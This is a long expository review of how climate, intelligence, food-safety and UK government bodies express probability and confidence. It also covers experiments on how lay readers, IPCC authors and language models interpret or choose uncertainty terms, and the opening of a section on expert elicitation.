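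The IPCC (2005) gave authors a likelihood scale and a confidence scale, both defined in numbers. "Very likely" meant a probability above 90 per cent, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct. A reader told with high confidence that an outcome was very likely could not tell whether to multiply the two figures, which gives 72 per cent, or to ignore one of them. Kent had seen the same problem in "we believe it likely". He counted both "we believe" and "likely" as 75 per cent, so taking the phrase literally would give 56 per cent. On the IPCC scale, "low confidence" meant about a 2 out of 10 chance of being correct, so a low-confidence finding was one that its authors thought was probably false.

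The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010 and made six recommendations on uncertainty. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* lists them with the panel's responses. The Council asked every working group to describe the amount of evidence and level of agreement behind its findings, and to explain how it reached its ratings. It said authors should use probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and should stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. It also asked for numbers alongside the likelihood terms and, where practical, formal expert elicitation (a structured procedure for getting experts' probability judgements).

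*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) kept the likelihood scale but removed the numbers from the confidence scale. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give a level of confidence or a probability. If only one of these holds, they do so when they can. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and readers should not interpret it as a probability. Authors should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they are including them.

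The IPCC responded to the Council by allowing authors to give a probability only where confidence is high or very high. This conflicts with the advice to use elicitation, because panels often most need a structured survey of expert opinion where evidence is weak. Some of the note's writers later allowed exceptions if authors state the lower confidence next to the probability.

### The ladder of precision

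The core of the 2010 note is a set of six levels of precision for describing a "variable". A variable can be any quantity or change that a panel wants to describe, such as the change in summer rainfall in a river valley by 2100.

- **A. The variable is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known.** The panel cannot tell whether rainfall will rise or fall. It assigns no confidence level and reports only the ratings for evidence and agreement. It explains what controls the rainfall, which indicators to watch and what conditions would lead to a rise or a fall.
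- **B. The direction is known but not the size.** The panel expects less rain and explains why it does not expect more. It gives a confidence level if it can.
- **C. The order of magnitude is known.** Rainfall will fall by tens of millimetres and not by hundreds. If this depends heavily on one assumption, the panel also assesses its confidence in that assumption.
- **D. A range is known.** The panel expects a fall of 20 to 80 millimetres. It gives the probability of this range if possible, and otherwise only its confidence. It explains what sets the outer limits and, where appropriate, how likely values beyond them are.
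- **E. A probability is known for an event or outcome.** The panel gives a 90 per cent chance that rainfall will fall by more than 20 millimetres. Its confidence should be high or very high, in which case it need not mention it.
- **F. A full distribution, or a set of distributions, is known.** The panel publishes the curves or their percentiles, describes its method and quantifies the tails as far as possible. Confidence should again be high or very high.

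At every level, the panel must also describe the evidence and agreement behind the finding in a "traceable account". The 2010 version added the set of distributions at level F, where the 2005 version mentioned only a single distribution. Authors can use the set to report an imprecise probability, but only if they have high confidence in it.

In 2005, the IPCC credited parts of this ladder to a paper published that year by Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai. Their proposal ran in the opposite order. Authors would start with a full distribution, which required justifying its shape and its 5th and 95th percentiles, and move down a step only when they could not defend the more precise statement. The bottom step was "effective ignorance", for cases where even the arguments about the direction of change were barely plausible. Their proposal distinguished this from an ambiguous direction, where good arguments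 exist on both sides, but the IPCC put both into level A.

The proposal illustrated its ladder with a chart from the IPCC's 2001 report, which showed how different pollutants and gases alter the Earth's energy balance. The chart gave an estimate for each, most with a range that the panel said had no statistical basis. The panel rated its understanding of most of them "very low", yet the chart made the estimate for mineral dust look like the same kind of knowledge as the estimate for greenhouse gases. Under the proposal, greenhouse gases would get a full distribution. Sulphate particles would get a range if the authors could defend one, and otherwise an order of magnitude or a direction. Mineral dust, whose range ran from cooling to warming, would get only a description of the arguments for either effect.

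Roger Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, raised the opposite worry, that people often invoke deep uncertainty to avoid quantification. Avoiding numbers causes trouble when one finding depends on another. If experts on ice put rapid melting at level A, experts on ports cannot calculate a probability of flooding. A panel can also choose a less precise level too easily, because "we do not know" is never proved wrong. The original proposal partly guarded against this by requiring authors to justify each step away from a number. Under the 2010 note, authors should use whichever form conveys the most information, but they do not have to explain why a more precise one was impossible.

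The ladder also works better for quantities than for single catastrophic events. A change in rainfall can have a known direction or order of magnitude before anyone knows its distribution, but a dam either collapses or does not. Without a defensible probability of collapse, the engineers would have to report at level A, where they should say which conditions make failure more likely. They could still use the ladder for quantities such as the size of the flood if the dam fails.

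### Low-probability, high-impact outcomes

Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the tails of distributions, in numbers if possible and otherwise in words. They reason that risk depends on both probability and consequence, so an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is large, long-lasting, widespread or irreversible. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from incomplete or competing theories, and they say that authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

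Requiring high confidence before giving a probability still makes tail risks harder to report. Evidence is usually weakest in the tail, so authors who follow the rule will often have a number for the middle of the range and only words for its extremes. In 2007, for example, the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was likely to be between 2 and 4.5°C and very unlikely to be below 1.5°C. It gave no likelihood for values above 4.5°C and said only that it could not exclude values substantially higher. Because "likely" meant a probability above 66 per cent, the finding still implied that the probability of exceeding 4.5°C was below 34 per cent. That limit is so high that the panel could usefully have printed it next to the words.

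When an outcome depends on an uncertain cause, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest assessing the cause and the effect separately. Engineers may have little idea whether water is eroding the inside of a dam, but be very sure that a failure would flood the hospital below it. They can then report with high confidence that the hospital would flood if the dam failed, and say that they do not know how likely a failure is. The city then knows enough to move the hospital's generators out of the basement. Such findings need careful wording, because a reader who overlooks the "if" will think the report predicts a flood.

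### Conditional probabilities in food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, turned this kind of conditional statement into a general procedure. It published guidance on uncertainty analysis in 2018 and a companion document on communicating uncertainty in 2019. Assessors first list everything that could make their conclusion wrong, then use a probability or a range of probabilities to express the combined effect of as many of these uncertainties as they can.

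Assessors list the uncertainties they cannot quantify separately, with the assumption they have made about each one. The published probability is therefore conditional on those assumptions. Assessors should not describe the unquantified uncertainties with words such as "unlikely" or "negligible", because these words imply a probability that they have said they cannot give. If they cannot quantify enough to answer the question, they should report the result as inconclusive.

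Suppose a panel finds a 1 to 5 per cent chance that children eat more of a contaminant than is safe, assuming that imported fish resemble the domestic fish it has tested. If the panel knows nothing about imported fish, the overall chance could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and only the conditional figure is informative. If the experts judge that the assumption has at least a 90 per cent chance of being true, the overall chance lies between 0.9 and 14.5 per cent. The upper limit is 90 per cent of the 5 per cent risk plus the full 10 per cent chance that the assumption is wrong. Ord and colleagues applied the same formula to flawed safety arguments. In this case, the calculation implies that testing some imported fish would do more good than refining the original estimate.

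The procedure partly addresses Cooke's complaint, since later calculations can use the conditional probability as long as they also include its assumptions. It does not account for uncertainties that nobody thought to list. Readers may also remember the percentage and forget the conditions, so the two belong in the same sentence.

### Reasonable worst cases in the UK register

The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified government assessment, rates each hazard by its "reasonable worst case", the most severe version that officials and experts consider plausible enough to prepare for. They leave out variations that they judge highly unlikely, and score the scenario's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, looking two years ahead for deliberate attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards.

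Planners need such a rule because a hospital cannot order beds for every imaginable epidemic. The scenario gives them a specific number of casualties or days without power to plan for. But the likelihood score applies only to that scenario. Milder floods than the one in the register are more probable, and worse ones do not appear in it. Officials also need to judge the probability of the most extreme outcomes, which they understand least, in order to leave out "highly unlikely" versions. If engineers thought internal erosion of the dam too speculative, for instance, they would build the scenario around extreme floods alone, and readers could not tell that a panel member had feared something worse.

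### How the scales treat small probabilities

The table sets the rules side by side. All the figures are percentages.

| Scale | Terms and numbers | Lowest band | Is confidence separate? | When no probability is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | Almost certainly not 7 ± 5; probably not 30 ± 10; about even 50 ± 10; probable 75 ± 12; almost certain 93 ± 6 | 2–12 | No | Use "possible" with no modifier, if the outcome is important |
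| ODNI, 2015 | Almost no chance 1–5; very unlikely 5–20; unlikely 20–45; roughly even 45–55; likely 55–80; very likely 80–95; almost certain 95–99 | 1–5 | Yes, and never in the same sentence | No specific rule; explain the causes of uncertainty |
| UK government yardstick, 2025 | Remote chance up to 5; highly unlikely 10–20; unlikely 25–35; realistic possibility 40–50; likely 55–75; highly likely 80–90; almost certain 95–100 | Above 0 to 5 | Yes: high, moderate or low | No specific rule; explain the remaining uncertainty |
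| IPCC, 2000 | Very low confidence 0–5; low 5–33; medium 33–67; high 67–95; very high 95–100 | 0–5 | No, confidence is itself a probability | Describe the state of knowledge in words |
| IPCC, 2005 | Exceptionally unlikely below 1; very unlikely below 10; unlikely below 33; about as likely as not 33–66; likely above 66; very likely above 90; virtually certain above 99 | Below 1 | Yes, but also in numbers | Describe evidence, agreement and governing factors |
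| Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2010 | Same terms as in 2005 | 0–1 | Yes, in words only | Rate evidence and agreement; explain governing factors and indicators |
| EFSA, 2018 | Almost impossible 0–1; extremely unlikely 1–5; very unlikely 5–10; unlikely 10–33; about as likely as not 33–66; likely 66–90; very likely 90–95; extremely likely 95–99; almost certain 99–100 | 0–1 | No, weak evidence widens the range | List unquantified uncertainties; report "inconclusive" if necessary |
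| UK risk register, 2025 | Scores 1 to 5: below 0.2; 0.2–1; 1–5; 5–25; above 25 | Below 0.2 | Not part of the scale | Describe and score a reasonable worst case |

The same word can mean different things on different scales. A 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" for an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" for a British one and "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. The IPCC's terms also overlap, because "unlikely" covers 0 to 33 per cent. It is therefore correct, but not very informative, to call a one-in-a-million event "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

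The lowest term on a likelihood scale can cover very different risks. The College of Policing's *Delivering effective analysis* gives the British yardstick, in which "remote chance" means any probability up to about 1 in 20. Risks of 1 in 25 and 1 in 100,000 are both remote chances, although the first is 4,000 times larger. If the event would cost $1 billion, the expected losses are $40 million and $10,000. An American analyst could call the first risk "almost no chance", but the second is below the lowest number on the American scale.

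The choice of term also depends on the period covered. A hazard with a 1 in 25 chance each year has an 87 per cent chance of happening at least once in 50 years if the years are independent. A British analyst could therefore describe it as a "remote chance" for this year and "highly likely" over 50 years.

All three models of the dam give a yearly chance of failure that is "remote" on the British scale and "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's, so either term would hide the panel's disagreement, just as "low" did. The UK register's scale separates the models, scoring their five-year chances of 4.9 per cent, 0.5 per cent and 0.005 per cent as 3, 2 and 1. But it gives every chance below 1 in 500 the same score.

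Kent had good reason to keep his scale coarse, because intelligence analysts seldom have evidence that could distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, and extra words would only create false precision. NASA's estimate for Bennu, however, is well supported, and replacing it with a word would discard most of the information. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer a distribution or a numerical range to the likelihood terms whenever authors have enough information. Giving the dam panel's full range would not be false precision either, since it implies no more knowledge than "exceptionally unlikely".

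### How authors apply the IPCC terms

Before 2010, the IPCC's three working groups used its scales differently. In the 2007 report, the physical science group mostly used likelihood, the impacts group combined likelihood and confidence, and the group on cutting emissions used only the terms for evidence and agreement. The IPCC hoped that the 2010 note would make the metrics easier to tell apart and the groups' use of them more consistent.

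Scott Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* examines how IPCC authors used and understood the terms in the three special reports that followed the Fifth Assessment Report. He notes that the IPCC had left its framework unchanged since 2010, although critics complained that authors had applied it inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between its three scales remained unclear.

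Some of the confusion comes from trying to separate likelihood from confidence at all. Supporters of the separation compared two forecasts. One was that human activity would likely warm the planet by 0.1 to 0.2°C per decade over the next few decades. The other was that greenhouse warming would likely increase rainfall in the Asian summer monsoon. Both had the same likelihood, but the monsoon forecast had a much greater chance of changing with new models. A reader who saw only the word "likely" would not know this.

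Critics replied that a likelihood already includes a level of confidence. A forecaster who gives a 99 per cent chance of rain is nearly certain of it, so she contradicts herself if she adds that her confidence in the forecast is low. The critics feared that authors would avoid such combinations by reporting only high-confidence findings, and that deeply uncertain outcomes would be left out of reports.

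The objection that low confidence contradicts a stated probability is right for probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent, but not for those in the middle. Someone can sensibly give an untested coin a 50 per cent chance of heads with low confidence, since later evidence could move the figure a long way in either direction. The extreme probabilities matter more for catastrophes. Calling an outcome "exceptionally unlikely" means being at least 99 per cent sure that it will not happen, and a panel with low confidence in its models can seldom justify that. It should give a wider range or report that it has no defensible probability.

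Neither the American nor the IPCC rule fully removes the problem. ODNI bans combining likelihood and confidence terms in one sentence, but readers still have to combine them before they can act. Under the IPCC's 2010 note, a likelihood without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence. A reader who does not know this convention cannot distinguish a well-supported probability from one whose writers forgot to state their confidence.

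The note was still in use early in the IPCC's current assessment cycle. In *Background material* for two IPCC workshops held in February, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) cited it as the basis for the panel's confidence statements. One aim of the workshops was to recommend how systematic literature reviews could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty, and the IPCC expected the results to guide Seventh Assessment Report authors. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the review by outside experts of the physical-science volume's first full draft for 10 August to 2 October, so any later change to the guidance would reach that volume's authors after much of their text had been written.

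## Experiments on how readers interpret uncertainty statements

An official scale works only if readers attach roughly the same numbers to the words as the writers do. Psychologists have tested this mainly with the IPCC's terms. They show people sentences from its reports and ask what probability the authors had in mind.

### Lay readers and the IPCC's terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 people, about 60 per cent of them students, through a newsletter at the University of Illinois. Each person read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of which the researchers had altered so that every uncertainty term appeared often enough. For each sentence, participants used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and also gave the lowest and highest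 values they thought would fit.

One group had no help with the terms. A second group could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower range within it. The table below compares the median answers of the first two groups with those of the last two.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers in the sentence |
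|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, readers interpreted them as closer to 50 per cent. The typical reader put "very unlikely" at 33 per cent, more than three times the highest probability the definition allows and no lower than the figure for "unlikely". A quarter of the participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70 per cent.

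Access to the table of definitions helped only a little. The researchers called a reader's range consistent if both ends lay inside the IPCC's band. Across the four terms, 6 per cent of ranges were consistent without the table and 13.5 per cent with it. Printing the IPCC's band in the sentence worked better, but 41 per cent of best estimates still fell outside the band, compared with 53 per cent when it was not printed.

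It isn't clear why so many people gave such answers. The scale may explain some of the drift, because careless answers near 0 or 100 per cent can err only toward the middle. But this would hardly move the typical answer from below 10 per cent to 33 per cent. Readers may also mix their own beliefs with what the authors meant. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences in this sample, but later studies of other samples found that people interpreted the terms in line with their existing beliefs.

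Budescu and colleagues worried that the drift would make the public underestimate climate change, because most of the IPCC's main findings are "likely" or "very likely". For an improbable catastrophe, the drift makes readers overestimate the risk. Suppose a report calls a flood that would cost $1 billion "very unlikely". Under the IPCC's definition, the expected loss is at most $100 million. A reader who takes the term to mean 33 per cent would calculate $330 million, and one who takes it to mean 17 per cent would calculate $170 million.

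The same team, joined by the psychologist Michael Smithson, repeated the test in 24 countries and published the results in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting, summarises them. The researchers collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with access to the table of definitions or with the numbers printed beside each term. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Those who saw the numbers in the sentences came closer to the definitions and distinguished the terms better. Their readings also differed less between languages, which matters because governments read the reports in translation.

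Another remedy is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) developed methods for doing this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. In the climate study, they chose the boundaries that best matched the numbers American participants attached to four terms in daily life. About 40 per cent of British and Australian participants' answers agreed with these new definitions, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's.

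Redefining the IPCC's probability bands to match how people use the words would make ordinary findings clearer, but it would make the labels less informative about tail risks. People use "very unlikely" for higher probabilities than the IPCC does, so the new band would have to be wider. A 1 in 10,000 risk would share its label with even larger risks than it does now, so a report on rare events would have to rely even more on printed numbers.

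Smithson writes in *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, a blog post on Shaping Tomorrow's World, that the IPCC amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 experiment. But the 2010 guidance kept the old bands, and in 2016 Budescu was still asking the panel to print a range every time it used a term.

Neither study can show how people read very small probabilities. "Very unlikely" was the lowest term in both, so participants never saw "exceptionally unlikely". On the 11.5-centimetre slider in the 2009 study, a probability of 1 in 1,000 was about a tenth of a millimetre from the end. Answer formats also affect the risks people state in surveys about AI. Only one of the 13 sentences clearly described a possible catastrophe, an abrupt change in the Atlantic's overturning circulation. Most participants were members of the public, and no participant had to make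 a decision based on what they read. A flood manager who uses probabilities every week may read the terms more accurately, or may only be more confident in a wrong reading.

### IPCC authors

The people who write IPCC reports don't always read the scale as the panel intends. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who were contributing to the panel's sixth round of assessments. In 2018, 346 of them opened the survey, although many skipped questions. The researchers asked what range of probabilities best fitted "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. Every expert saw the combinations both in isolation and in sentences from IPCC reports.

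| Wording | Share of experts' ranges inside the IPCC's band |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The experts did better than the Illinois readers, few of whom gave ranges that fitted the definitions. But even with high confidence, at least half of the experts' ranges lay partly or wholly outside the official band. The scale is evidently hard to remember. Even the published article gives the band for "exceptionally unlikely" as 0 to 10 per cent, when the IPCC's is 0 to 1 per cent. The survey did not test that term, so the error does not affect the results in the table.

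The stated confidence level also affected how the experts interpreted probability terms. Under the IPCC's rules, "very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent whatever the confidence, but when the experts saw "medium confidence", they gave wider ranges that lay closer to 50 per cent. Kause and colleagues contrast this with the argument by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill that a wider range deserves more confidence. The two can be reconciled if experts who widen the range on seeing "medium confidence" are working out, as in the nested-set model, what range would be safe to rely on with high confidence. This is sensible, but it is not part of the IPCC's rules, and a reader cannot tell whether a particular author has already widened the range in this way.

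Under the 2010 guidance, findings that rest on limited evidence and low agreement should get no confidence level. The surveyed experts could decline to give one, but only 12 per cent did so for this combination. If authors do the same, the reports will contain confidence levels for some of the findings that experts understand least. The question was abstract, though, and authors working on a real chapter have colleagues and reviewers who might correct them.

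Reported use of the guidance varied by discipline. Among physical scientists, 81 per cent said that they always or very frequently followed it, compared with 53 per cent of social scientists and 50 per cent of engineers. Some respondents doubted that it suited their subject. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Assessments of catastrophic risk often depend on how governments, companies or the public will behave, so they need contributions from disciplines in which fewer experts follow the guidance.

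### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but leave readers with different impressions. "There is a small possibility of flooding" directs attention to how a flood could happen, while "flooding is unlikely" directs attention to why it probably won't. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared such phrases in eight experiments with 4,150 participants.

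In one experiment, 481 people in the UK completed several tasks that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Both groups put the probability near 20 per cent, though the figure for "unlikely" was slightly higher. They also chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. Of those given "unlikely", 97 per cent chose a reason against the flood, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 20 per cent of those given "a small possibility".

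The wording also affected whether people thought the scientists disagreed. Participants imagined a round-table discussion in which one scientist described a rise in temperature. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48 per cent thought the speaker disagreed with the others, compared with 22 per cent when the scientist called it "a small possibility". In everyday conversation, people often say "that's unlikely" to contradict someone, and readers seem to carry this meaning over to forecasts.

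Another task used a graph showing how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise. Participants chose a value to complete the sentence they had seen. When the sentence used "unlikely", 60 per cent chose a value that no model had produced, compared with 11 per cent when it used "a small possibility". People who correctly answered every question about the graph chose extreme values as often as the others, so misreading the graph does not explain this difference.

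In a report on tail risk, experts may use "unlikely" for an outcome that several of their models produce, while readers take it to mean an outcome that none of the models produces. In the dam example, the engineers might call a failure from rapid internal erosion unlikely because only one of their three models includes it, and a reader could conclude that none of the models includes it.

The effects varied in strength. In an experiment with newspaper headlines and 414 participants, people thought more scientists would agree with a "small possibility" of a temperature rise than with an "unlikely" one. The difference was 1.17 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of wording. For a fall in rainfall, it was only 0.21. The effect was also weaker when the projected values exceeded participants' own expectations. Catastrophic outcomes usually go beyond what readers expect, so wording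 may matter less for them than the largest effects suggest.

In a further experiment, 802 people read an IPCC projection that warming might reach 3°C. Those who saw "a 10–33% probability" thought that more scientists agreed, and paid more attention to the possibility that it would happen, than those who saw "unlikely". "A small probability" had the same advantages. Saying that warming would "likely" stay below 3°C, which is equivalent, did no better than "unlikely". Readers' concern about climate change did not differ between the four versions.

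There is some evidence that the wording of a probability can change what readers do. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people played a computer game with a risk of landslides. Players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" evacuated less often than those who read that it had "a small probability", although the risk was the same. A game with no real losses is weak evidence about evacuations, but it suggests how a reader could assign too high a probability to "unlikely" and still take the word to mean that nothing needs to be done.

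Replacing "unlikely" with "a small possibility" would therefore correct the emphasis but leave the size of the risk unclear. The participants took both phrases to mean a probability between 15 and 25 per cent, which would overstate a 1 in 1,000 risk more than a hundredfold. The positive wording can also mislead when experts disagree, because a reader may infer consensus from "there is a small possibility". A reader who suspects a dispute from "unlikely" would be right in that case, although the word is not evidence of one.

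### "Can" and "cannot be ruled out"

Reports on severe outcomes often use phrases that are not on any official scale. A headline that the sea "can" rise by 2 metres is as vague about the probability as "cannot be ruled out". In *It can become 5 °C warmer*, Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018) studied such statements in five experiments and describe an "extremity effect", in which people use "can" for the most extreme outcomes in a set of projections. People who see projections of 1 to 5°C of warming tend to say that it can get 5°C warmer, although 2°C is also possible and may be much more probable.

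When describing the same graph, people tend to use "can" for the top of the range and "unlikely" for values beyond it. A writer who changes "a rise of 2 metres is unlikely" to "the sea can rise by 2 metres" may think that only the tone has changed. But a reader may take the first sentence to mean that 2 metres is outside the projected range, and the second to mean that it is the upper limit. A report could prevent this confusion by stating the whole range and saying where in it the outcome lies.

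The results for "unlikely" don't directly apply to "cannot be ruled out", the IPCC's phrase for a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres. The phrase contains a negative, but it denies that the outcome is impossible, so it could direct attention toward the outcome, as "a small possibility" does. It could also sound like a reluctant concession about something the scientists don't expect. A panel could test this cheaply before publication by asking readers to complete the sentence "A rise of 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because ...". If most gave reasons why the ice might collapse, they would be reading the phrase as a warning. The panel could also ask readers for a probability, to see whether they understood that the scientists couldn't give one.

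### Ranges and disagreement among experts

Readers notice how wide a printed range is. In the 2009 experiment, one group saw "very unlikely" with the IPCC's full range of 0 to 10 per cent, and another saw it with a range only 5 percentage points wide. The ranges participants gave in response spanned 20 points in the first group and 12 in the second. Budescu and colleagues therefore advised authors to fit the range to the evidence for each finding instead of always using the default. For example, a report could use "likely" for two findings but print 66 to 85 per cent beside one and 80 to 90 per cent beside the other.

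Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) found, in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, that people perceive wide intervals as less certain. This is a problem for the nested-set approach, because a panel that widens its range to gain confidence may sound less sure. The panel could reduce the confusion by printing both the narrow and the wide interval with the chance that each contains the true value, so that readers can see how much the extra width raises that chance.

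A wide range can arise because the experts all agree that the evidence permits anything within it, or because each expert holds a precise view that the others reject. Smithson called the first case imprecision and the second conflict, and studied the difference between them. For example, two witnesses to a robbery might both say that the car was either blue or green, or one might say it was blue and the other that it was green. The listener is left with the same two colours in both cases. In experiments with choices of this kind, Smithson found that people generally preferred the shared but vague account, and that they trusted sources less when the sources contradicted each other.

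A panel that wants readers to trust it therefore has a reason to present a dispute as a shared range. If the engineers in the dam example gave only their full range, they might sound more credible than if each gave a separate figure, but the city would not learn that they disagree about erosion. Readers who learn of the disagreement may trust the panel somewhat less, but they can see how to resolve it.

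Experiments that ask only which source people prefer can't show whether a detailed account of a dispute would help an official make a better decision about a dam. An official who has to choose between a survey and a new spillway can use the reasons behind the dispute, whereas a listener comparing witnesses in a robbery case has no use for them.

### Trust

Experts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop believing them. One IPCC author in the survey by Kause and colleagues complained that uncertainty statements had undermined the findings with the public and the media, and that people used these statements to dismiss the reports entirely.

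*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, on whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants read figures such as the unemployment rate, either alone or with a numerical range or a verbal caveat that the true value could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty when the text mentioned it, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly in response to the verbal caveats.

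The results support printing a range whenever experts can defend one, but they are less reassuring about deep uncertainty. Statisticians have an accepted method for calculating the range around an unemployment rate, and publishing it shows that they know how far off they could be. A panel that has no defensible probability for the collapse of an ice sheet often has to explain this in words, which reduced trust more than ranges did. It may still be able to give a number for part of what it knows, such as the upper limit that the IPCC's 2007 findings implied for the chance of a high climate sensitivity. The results don't establish whether such a limit protects trust as well as an ordinary range does, because the participants were judging official statistics, not warnings about disasters.

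A report should also aim for more than trust. If the evidence on a catastrophe is weak, readers should rely on the report's estimate less than they would on an unemployment figure, and a format that kept their trust high anyway would mislead them.

### Language models as writers of risk statements

People increasingly use language models to explain technical results, so the models now write uncertainty statements too. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine models could choose suitable terms to describe a set of predictions. They gave each model 100 simulated probability estimates for an event such as a flood or a severe drug reaction, and asked it to choose one of the seven IPCC likelihood terms and one of seven uncertainty terms ranging from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

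The researchers scored the models mainly on whether they used stronger terms for higher probabilities, with 1 as the best score. Models also lost points if they never used some of the terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and chose the same term every time it saw the same prediction. Its choices differed from reference values for the terms, taken partly from the IPCC, by an average of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models were much smaller, and their reported errors ranged from 24 to 41 points.

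All nine models did badly on uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and none scored above 0.40. They mostly chose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates they saw were close together or further apart. Giving them the correct summary figures did not help, so they seem to have had trouble choosing the words, not just doing the arithmetic. A model that summarises a report might therefore state the likelihood correctly but describe poorly supported and well-supported estimates in the same terms.

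The low scores may exaggerate the problem. The researchers varied uncertainty by changing how much data each prediction supposedly rested on, but even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. "Somewhat certain" fairly describes many of them, yet a model lost points if it never called them "completely uncertain." When the researchers scored the same answers by the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

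Like the experiments with human readers, the test left out the probabilities that matter most for catastrophes. The lowest central value in any prediction was 5 per cent, and every prediction came from a single known distribution. Summarising the dam report would be harder, because the model would have to convey a disagreement between three methods.

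## Expert elicitation and how well it measures tails

A range beside a likelihood term helps readers only if the experts arrived at it soundly. When data and models cannot supply a probability, a panel can use expert elicitation. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement to a 1975 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, which found large differences between experts.

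Expert elicitation suits quantities that researchers could measure in principle but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. It is unnecessary for quantities already known precisely, such as the speed of light, and it cannot help in a field that has no relevant measurements. There may also be no experts at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour, as many catastrophes do.

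### From question to probability

An elicitation starts with a question defined so precisely that someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it meant. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) defined "dieback" of the Amazon rainforest as at least half of its current area turning into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland, assuming that people clear no more than 20 per cent of it. Experts can still misunderstand careful definitions. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) had to discard answers from one expert who had understood the ice processes differently and from another who had misread the baseline.

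The organisers test the questions and then train the experts to state their beliefs as percentiles. The true value should fall below an expert's 5th percentile 5 per cent of the time and above her 95th percentile another 5 per cent, so the two percentiles enclose a 90 per cent range.

It is best to ask experts for the extremes before the middle, because people who first commit to a best estimate tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow. The briefing note for the ice-sheet study had blanks for the 5, 95 and 50 per cent values, in that order. But *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks Using Structured Expert Judgments*, a later reworking of the study, shows one of the questions with the 50 per cent blank in the middle, so the organisers may not have kept to the note's order.

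To get a range of probabilities for a single event, Kriegler and colleagues first asked the expert whether the event was more likely to happen than not. They next asked which likelihood terms the expert could rule out, and only then asked for the lowest and highest probability.

Experts should write down the reasons for their percentiles. A glaciologist might explain that a glacier could grow if winter snowfall increases, or lose a great deal of ice if the floating shelves in front of it break up. Readers can check these reasons against later evidence long before they can check the percentiles. Finally, the organisers show the experts the results, let them revise their answers, and combine the answers into one distribution if a decision requires it.

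### Four ways of handling disagreement

Suppose half the engineers on a dam panel believe that water is eroding the dam from inside, and half do not. The main elicitation protocols would treat this split in different ways.

In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons over several rounds. They see each other's reasons and can revise their estimates. The organisers hope the estimates converge, and can average them if they don't. Convergence may mean that the experts have learned from each other, or only that some have tired of being outliers, and the final figure looks the same in both cases. According to *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change*, many climate experts refuse to take part in Delphi surveys, and those who do hold views too diverse for a single probability distribution to represent.

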